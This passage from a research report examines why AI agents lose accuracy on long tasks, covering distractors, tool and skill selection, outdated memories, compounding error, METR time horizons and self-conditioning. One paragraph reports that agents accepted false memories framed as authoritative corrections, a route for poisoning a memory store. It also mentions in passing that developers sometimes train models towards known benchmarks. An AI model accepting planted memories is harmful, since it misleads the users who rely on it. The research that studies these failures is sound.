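| gpt-oss-120b | Documents | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
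| gpt-oss-120b | Customer service | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Documents | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Customer service | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |

The results varied widely by task and model. On mathematics, distractors hurt Gemini and gpt-oss no more than unrelated text did, but they cut DeepSeek's score almost in half. On customer service, which is closest to an agent's ordinary work, all three models' scores fell to about 25%, and an unrelated chat alone lowered each score by more than 25 points. A plausible reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, while a customer service agent has to take its facts and instructions from the surrounding text.

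Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report an average drop of 38.3% with distractors. They average scores using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. With an ordinary average, the drop would be about 29%.

As distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and got more answers wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning often lowers accuracy in these conditions, but a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Giving the models tools such as a search function and a calculator raised their scores when nothing was added to the input, but lowered them when any of the three kinds of text was added.

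### Choosing among tools and skills

An agent can run into distractors before it opens any files, because its list of tools is also text. Many companies connect tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model has to choose a tool from names, descriptions and input formats alone. If an accounting agent has one tool for posting an entry and another for posting an adjustment, their descriptions may be as easy to confuse as Chroma's near-misses.

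*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which a list of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. It also cites Anthropic's observation that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew, including one that went from 1 tool to 11,100. Such comparisons show the effect of the number of tools only if the tasks stay the same. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents did worse on tasks for which more tools were available. But they also did worse on those tasks without the tools, when they had to click on the screen instead, so the tasks were harder to begin with.

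Experiments with skills avoid this problem. A skill is a written procedure that an agent can load when it needs it. Until then, the model has only the skill's name and a short description. An experimenter can keep the task and the right skill fixed and add other skills to the library. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, choosing the extra ones at random. The main drop came between 1 and 10 skills, mostly in weaker models, and little changed after that. In most failures, agents didn't call any skill, and they rarely chose a wrong one.

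*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) reports that, with libraries of 5 to 200 skills, accuracy held steady up to a certain library size and then fell sharply. Similar skill descriptions played a central role in the errors.

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on similarity, because it kept the number of extra skills at 50 and changed only their type. It scored each model's selection with F1, as in GraphWalks, so missed skills and unneeded ones both lower the score.

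| Model | 50 unrelated skills | 50 very similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

This probably explains why Han and colleagues saw so few wrong choices, since a randomly chosen skill seldom looks like the right one.

The number of extra skills also matters, but stronger models can handle more. Zhu and colleagues measured how many extra skills it took for F1 to fall by at least 0.10 and not recover. The threshold was about 26 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 55 for GPT-5.5 and almost 200 for Opus 4.7. With 50,000 extra skills, Opus still had an F1 of 0.46, though in 40% of cases it selected none of the skills it needed.

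Strong models can also use skills that a request doesn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 requests that shared a topic with a skill but didn't need it. The models that were best at using skills tended to be worse at ignoring unneeded ones, although the models differed on only 9 of the 53 requests.

### Outdated and conflicting memories

Some agents store notes from earlier tasks and search them later. When a note goes out of date, the store contains both the old fact and its replacement. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026), Ding, Li and colleagues measured how often a trip-planning agent followed a valid update to an earlier preference. They added eight memories of different kinds without changing the question or the correct memory. The agent found memories either by matching keywords or by comparing meanings with an embedding model.

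| Eight added memories | Followed the update, keyword search | Followed the update, embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Unrelated | 82% | 66% |
| Repeated old history | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same item | 34% | 40% |

Under keyword search, the errors came from the search, not from the model being confused by the conflict. The search passed only three memories to the model, and when values conflicted, the correct one was among them 34% of the time. Whenever it was there, the model used it correctly. Under embedding search, both the search and the model made errors. The search passed on the correct memory in 54% of cases, and the model followed it in 74% of those.

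When a false memory reaches the model, its wording affects how often the agent accepts it. In a separate experiment, agents accepted false memories presented as recent remarks at most 2% of the time. They accepted those presented as authoritative corrections 26% of the time with keyword search and 14% with embedding search. An old policy headed "Correction" could therefore be more dangerous than one that is merely filed last. Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off, at least in the main comparison, so turning it on might reduce the losses that occur after the search.

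Deleting old facts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a later question may ask about them. In *MINTEval*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems on histories with frequent revisions. On average, the systems correctly answered 47.5% of simple questions about the latest state, but only 21.0% of questions about an earlier state. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which memory stores that keep everything tend to return outdated facts, while stores that rewrite their contents to stay small also lose facts that never changed.

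### How much the strongest models resist

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, but MRCR, the search test from the previous section, gives some indication of how they would do. As Chroma points out, MRCR is partly a test of distractors, because the other poems about tapirs are near-misses. GPT-6 Astra still scored close to perfect, so the best models can evidently keep very similar texts apart when the request specifies how they differ. MRCR doesn't test whether a model would notice that a folder holds two conflicting policies, or work out which one is current.

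### What a filter can lose

If distractors lower accuracy, one remedy is to filter them out before the model starts work, but the filter may also remove something the task needs. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran the same tasks with no skill, with the right skill, and with the right skill plus five distractors, so their results can be used to compare the harm of keeping distractors with the harm of losing the right skill.

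Suppose a filter removes every distractor but also discards the right skill with probability $q$. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 88% of runs with the right skill alone and in 18% without it, so its expected success rate with the filter is

$$0.88(1-q) + 0.18q = 0.88 - 0.70q$$

Without the filter, Opus succeeded in 80% of runs, so the filter helps only if $q$ is below $0.08/0.70$, or about 11%. The last column gives the corresponding limit for other models.

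| Model | No skill | Right skill only | Right skill and five distractors | Highest tolerable $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 88% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 80% | 76% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 72% | 70% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% | 66% | 54% | 24% |

These limits are rough. All the scores are multiples of 2 points, which suggests about 50 runs per condition, so the drop in Gemini's score from distractors may be a difference of one run. Zhu and colleagues also chose tasks that models mostly fail without the skill, so a missing skill lowers scores more than usual. Filtering would help more in a larger library with more near-duplicates.

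Automatic filters sometimes discard information that the task requires. Lee, Jo and colleagues found this when they tried three methods that use a language model to reorganize or improve the context. The methods also removed only some of the noise, and none helped much. Shortening a document to a brief description carries a similar risk. When Han and colleagues put the full text of a skill into the context from the start, models identified more often that they needed it, though they followed it no more faithfully.

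## How small error rates add up over a long task

The experiments on length and distractors mostly measured how often a model gets one answer right. A long task needs many right decisions in a row, so an error rate that looks negligible for a single step can make the whole run likely to fail. The arithmetic is simple but hard to apply to real agents, because nobody can observe per-step reliability directly. Researchers can measure how success falls as tasks get longer, but more than one explanation fits that pattern.

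### From one step to a whole run

Let $r_t$ be the probability that an agent does step $t$ correctly, given that it did all the earlier steps correctly. A run of $H$ dependent steps then goes right from start to finish with probability

$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_H$$

If every step has the same reliability $r$, this becomes $P = r^H$.

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
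|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The chance of success falls to 50% after $\ln 0.5 / \ln r$ steps, where $r$ is the reliability of each step. When $r$ is close to 1, this is roughly $0.69/(1-r)$, which gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

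Textbook versions of the formula assume that errors are independent. The first line above doesn't need that assumption, because each $r_t$ already takes the earlier steps into account. The shorter form $r^H$ needs a similar assumption, that a correct run so far makes the next step neither easier nor harder, and it also requires all steps to be equally difficult.

The steps in a real task vary in difficulty. Suppose 99 steps each have a reliability of 99.9% and one has 50%. The average is 99.4%, and putting it into the formula gives a success rate of 55%. The true rate is 45%, because the one hard step halves the chances of the whole run. The law firm's task was probably like this, since the result depended mainly on whether the model looked for one addendum.

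The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they matter, the effective reliability of a step rises to $1-(1-r)(1-c)$. With $r$ at 99% and $c$ at 90%, that is 99.9%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is the main reason to check work between steps. Mistakes that cause further mistakes have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for the agent to recover after its first error.

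The idea of a "failed step" fits the accounting run only loosely. If each of its 19 steps were 99% reliable, all of them would succeed 83% of the time. But the decisive mistake was failing to open the addendum, which the model could have done at almost any point before its final answer, so no single step is clearly the one that failed.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are hard to count and compare, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Length matters, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

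The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In slightly rearranged form, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^{\beta}}$$

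where $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $T$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls around that point. $T$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out as $T \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A ten-hour task might instead involve debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

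### From a half-life to a falling hazard

METR's curve describes the data without explaining it. A natural way to get an explanation is to treat each human minute of a task as a step with a fixed chance of failure. Success then halves every time the task grows by another $T$:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T}$$

This is the continuous form of $r^H$, and also the law of radioactive decay, with $T$ as the half-life. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and in this model it is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls proposing a constant hazard rate in 2025 as the simplest default until evidence overturned it.

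In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data to test whether an AI agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) compares this to a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, so if every cell carried the same risk, whales would die of cancer before reaching maturity. They don't, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors.

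To find out, Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T)^{k}}$$

The extra number $k$ controls how the hazard changes over time, since the hazard is proportional to $t^{\,k-1}$. If $k=1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as in the half-life model. The hazard rises if $k$ is above 1, as with a part that wears out, and falls if $k$ is below 1. At $k=0.6$, each doubling of elapsed time lowers the hazard by about 24%.

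Every model had a $k$ below 1, as did humans, at about 0.37. Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the estimates as clustered around 0.6. In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, convinced by the finding that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, because a curve with an additional parameter always fits at least as well.

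Newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but $k$ hardly changed. A separate analysis in a March 2026 post by METR (2026) on its modelling choices supports this. METR tested how well about a dozen curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best was a version of its own curve that forced all models to share the same steepness, which suggests that progress has mostly stretched the curve without changing its shape.

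To see how much the shape matters, take three performers that all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The length at which success equals $p$ is

$$t_p = T \left( \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5} \right)^{1/k}$$

For $p=0.8$ the fraction in brackets is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours with a constant hazard and $10 \times 0.322^{1.67}$, or 1.5 hours, with $k=0.6$.

| | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical agent ($k=0.6$) | Human ($k=0.37$) |
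|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

An agent with a falling hazard is more likely to finish very long tasks, and less likely to finish short ones, than one that follows the half-life model. The agent with $k=0.6$ is three times as likely to finish a week's work, but it fails one-hour tasks more than twice as often.

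### What happens near 99%

The bottom row of the table is not very reliable. No meaningful task takes a person 0.4 seconds, so at least for humans the curve must be wrong that far from the middle. For agents, 31 seconds is more believable but no better supported. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. A combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two curves are almost the same near 50%, but Ord notes that at 99% the Weibull horizon is one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible curve before considering the data, and concludes that the horizon at 99% is deeply uncertain.

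More data like the current data wouldn't help much. An agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of one length without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds more than 99% of the time at that length. METR's early 2026 suite had about 230 tasks in total, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks would also have to be extremely well made. If one task in 50 were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

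A few failures on easy tasks can make an agent look better at long ones, as an example in METR's March post shows. METR's standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and the curve has to flatten to fit those failures. METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

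This uncertainty matters because many uses need a high success rate. For a firm that lets an agent post entries unsupervised, the task length at which the agent fails half the time is of little use. By the table's figures, the same agent could be reliable enough for nine-minute tasks or only for half-minute ones, and the published data can't show which.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The falling hazard may reflect differences between tasks rather than a change in the agent during a run. METR's scores record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so Hamilton and Ord infer the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones. Those tasks may differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant.

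Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent gets each step right 50% of the time on hard tasks and 99% of the time on easy ones. After eight steps, the agent is still on track in $0.5^8 = 0.4\%$ of the hard runs and $0.99^8 = 92.3\%$ of the easy ones, which averages to 46% across all runs. Someone who knew only the mean per-step reliability, 74.5%, would have predicted $0.745^8$, or about 9.5%.

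| Step | Chance of failing at this step, all runs together | Runs still correct afterwards | Share of those that are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 74.5% | 66% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 61.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 51.2% | 94% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 46.3% | 99.6% |

The hazard for the whole group drops from 25.5% to 1.4% because the hard runs have failed and the remaining runs are nearly all easy. No agent has become more reliable. A mixture of hard and easy tasks therefore makes success more common than the average reliability would imply, whereas a mixture of hard and easy steps within one task makes it rarer.

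The same thing can be done with a continuous range of difficulty, and the result is surprisingly neat. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard $\mu$ per hour, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/T$. The average success rate at length $t$ is then

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-T\mu}\, e^{-\mu t}\, d\mu = \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

which is exactly METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. Any Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 can also be written as a mixture of constant hazards, with a different distribution of difficulties. Average success rates at different lengths therefore can't show whether agents become more reliable during a run.

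METR has published results from repeated attempts at the same task, which give better evidence. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. GPT-5 was closer to agent A from the first section, which always completes some tasks and never completes others, than to agent B, which has the same chance on every task. Tasks of equal length clearly differ a lot in difficulty for an agent, and this must account for at least part of the falling hazard.

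Better error correction may not explain all of the difference between 0.37 and 0.6. Hamilton interprets the difference to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep a higher background rate of random failure. That is plausible for humans, and something similar could happen to a lesser degree in agents. But the difference could also arise because human professionals vary more than models do. A task in an unfamiliar programming language might be hopeless for one contractor and routine for another, and pooling their attempts would lower $k$ even if no one corrected errors any better.

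### Whether a fresh agent starts at a higher risk

These two interpretations lead to opposite conclusions about whether to split a task. If the hazard really is highest at the start of a run, an agent that has worked successfully for an hour is worth keeping, because giving each part of the task to a new agent would expose every part to the high-risk early period.

With $k=0.6$ and a 10-hour horizon, splitting a task among fresh agents appears to make success much less likely. One agent completes a 10-hour task 50% of the time. If ten fresh agents each did an hour's work, each would succeed 84% of the time, and all ten would succeed $0.84^{10}$, or about 17.5%, of the time. With a constant hazard, each fresh agent would succeed 93.3% of the time, and all ten would succeed $0.933^{10}$, or 50%, of the time, the same as the single agent.

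The toy example of easy and hard tasks shows how this calculation can go wrong. If each eight-step task is split into eight one-step tasks, the pieces of an easy task are all easy. Fresh agents complete all eight with probability $0.99^8$, just as one agent would, and the pieces of a hard task fail as often as before. The overall success rate therefore stays at 46%. Raising the average single-step success rate of 74.5% to the eighth power instead gives 9.5%, which wrongly suggests that splitting sharply lowers the success rate. This calculation treats the pieces of one task as random draws from the pool of all short tasks.

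So the Weibull fit alone is not an argument against splitting. The objection holds only to the extent that the hazard falls within individual runs, which the fit can't establish. There are some good reasons to expect that it falls somewhat. An agent that has learned its way around a set of folders, or worked out what an ambiguous request means, could lose that knowledge in a restart, and its replacement may make mistakes it would have avoided. How much of the 50% would be lost depends on how much of that knowledge the handover passes on.

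Another limitation of METR's data is that METR deliberately left out work that divides easily into independent pieces. The curves therefore come from tasks that are least natural to split, and they are poor evidence about a job like processing 300 invoices, which an agent could do one at a time.

### How long a task agents can finish in late 2026

The time horizons METR measured for AI agents grew so fast in 2026 that its tasks could no longer measure the longest ones reliably. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of the year.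 She reports that within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of METR's measurements, which added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of around seven months.

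A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In the compounding formula, this corresponds to cutting the error rate at each step by 90%. If $k$ stays at 0.6, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor. An agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours and a 99% horizon of about two minutes, though the 99% figure is subject to all the doubts about the tail.

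The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could affect the doubling time as well.

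METR also tried tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, though, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models probably do worse on tasks like these because developers train them heavily on problems with a quick, reliable check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers have no comparable signal for whether a research direction will prove useful in six months.

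### Agents at work

The horizon for everyday work is much lower in data from inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts requests that its own researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length unaided, whatever the overall success rate was. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since people also interrupt an agent because they are impatient or have changed their minds.

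In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a later set of OpenAI figures that measure unaided work directly. Agents completed 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours without help, but this average again mixes easy and hard tasks, here in a real workplace. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

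In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used company data to estimate horizons at 80% success. Faisal quotes the results as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for equally strong models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam derived those longer horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability, so both figures in each ratio are estimates.

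OpenAI's two figures can be checked roughly against each other. A success rate of 46% at 2 to 4 hours suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. The 80% horizon would then be 48 minutes with a constant hazard and 23 minutes with $k=0.6$. Naam's 16 minutes is much closer to 23, as expected if workplace tasks vary in difficulty at least as much as METR's do. This check assumes that both figures count unaided success in the same way.

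The research institute Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models, none of which reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A model that meets two thirds of the criteria on every task might not produce a single piece of work that Epoch would accept, since an employer usually needs all the important parts to be right. Epoch didn't measure its results as a time horizon, so they can't be placed on METR's curve.

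Several differences between benchmarks and workplaces help explain the gap between a working week and a few hours. One is whose time is used to measure the length of a task. METR uses professionals who start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would be faster. If an experienced employee needs a third of the time (an invented ratio), an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale has a horizon of about 13 hours when the company measures it in that employee's time.

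Workplace requests also differ in kind from the tasks in METR's original suite, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and an automatic check. Requests at work often leave out information the sender takes for granted, so the agent has to find it in old messages or ask. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running a program on it. A colleague may refuse to merge code that passes every test. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that developers sometimes train models towards well-known benchmarks.

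OpenAI and METR also collect their figures differently. OpenAI's figure on interventions covers the six months before September, so it includes models older than GPT-6 Astra, while METR's headline figures are for the newest models. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may give agents more ambitious tasks as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down, and some of those tasks may be impossible for anyone.

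A one-week horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can close the law firm's December books alone. Much of the information the task requires is in the firm's own files and habits, and there is no equivalent of a test suite to flag a cost entered in the wrong place.

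## Whether length, step count or earlier mistakes cause the decline

An agent may fail at a long task because its context has grown, because it has more steps to get wrong, or because an early mistake spoils the later work. Experiments support each cause, and their relative importance depends on the model and the task. In a simple arithmetic test, models made more errors after seeing their own past errors, but not when they reasoned before each answer. In realistic runs, however, agents rarely notice and undo a wrong decision without external feedback, such as a failing test.

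### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent that carries a bank balance through 30 adjustments usually gets the right result, but usually gets the wrong one after 300. If length is the cause, the growing record of past adjustments makes each new one harder. If the number of steps is the cause, the last adjustment is as easy as the first, and small risks add up as in $r^H$. If earlier mistakes are the cause, the agent works well until its first slip and worse afterwards. An experimenter can change the run in three ways and look at how accurately the agent does the later steps:

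| Change | If length is the cause | If the number of steps is the cause | If earlier mistakes are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the context but keep every step | Later steps improve | No change | Later steps improve only if the deleted text contained mistakes |
| Give all the steps in one request | Little change, because the text is about as long | No change | Unclear, because the model can still make mistakes in its working |
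| Replace past mistakes with correct answers of the same length | No change | No change | Later steps improve |

A mistake can affect later steps in two ways. The wrong balance carries forward, so every later balance is wrong even if the agent adds each adjustment correctly. Seeing the mistake may also make the agent worse at adding. To isolate the second effect, the experimenter has to calculate the correct answer for each step from the agent's own previous balance instead of the true one.

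### Planting errors in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it can fail only in execution.

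With reasoning switched off, five of the seven models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have produced the same proportion of error-free runs.

To find out why accuracy declines, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, although the history stayed about the same length. They call this further drop *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in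 the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they did worse as the share of errors in the history increased.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in this test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result rather than to continue the text. Second, reasoning from earlier turns is deleted, so the models reason afresh each turn. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

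Asking models to recheck their previous total didn't solve the problem. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns helped, as we would expect if earlier mistakes cause the decline. The model can do without older turns in this task because the next total depends only on the current one, which is not true of most office work.

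Evidence of self-conditioning in agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a failed search because it has nothing better to try, and it might do the same even if it couldn't see its earlier attempts.

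### Assumptions made too early

In conversation, a model can go wrong by answering before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, but a model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say 3.

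Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came one piece at a time than when it came whole. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one list kept 95.1% of their original performance. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

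Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed missing details, offered complete solutions too early, and then relied on those solutions after new facts had contradicted them. Two repairs that repeat the user's information help to show how much harm the earlier conversation does:

| How the model receives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
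| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o ends up with the same information as in the second row but scores 14 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Length is an unlikely explanation because these conversations are short. The number of turns doesn't explain the decline well either, because in a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause it, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

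The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the arithmetic results. A model can add the next number correctly even without checking whether its earlier totals were right, but it may treat a half-finished program as something to build on. The reasoning models also wrote responses about a third longer, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions.

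Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that these results show a lack of ability. They argue that the model misjudges what the user wants, and that the failure lies in the interaction between user and model. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), reported in *Found in Conversation*, gives this some support. They trained small models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would to the whole instruction. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance, so they evidently had the ability, though the paper reports that even frontier models still had the problem in May 2026.

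A false belief can also persist when no user is involved. Breunig gives the example of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that played the video game Pokémon Red. To get past a thirsty guard, the player must give him lemonade in the 1996 original but tea in the 2004 remake. The agent was playing the original but spent many hours looking for the tea, which isn't in that version. Breunig uses the term *context poisoning* for cases where an error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it.

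Context poisoning differs from self-conditioning because the model doesn't have to make new mistakes. Each step of the search for the tea could have been sensible if there had been tea to find. Deleting old text would help only if it removed every mention of the tea, and even then the model might mention the tea again if the idea came from its training data.

### Mittal's case for step count

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps causes the decline and context length doesn't. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of its four kinds of task, the model receives a series of operations, such as transfers between accounts or edits to a short string, and must report the final result. Mittal gave the models the same operations in three ways, with between 2 and 32 operations per task:

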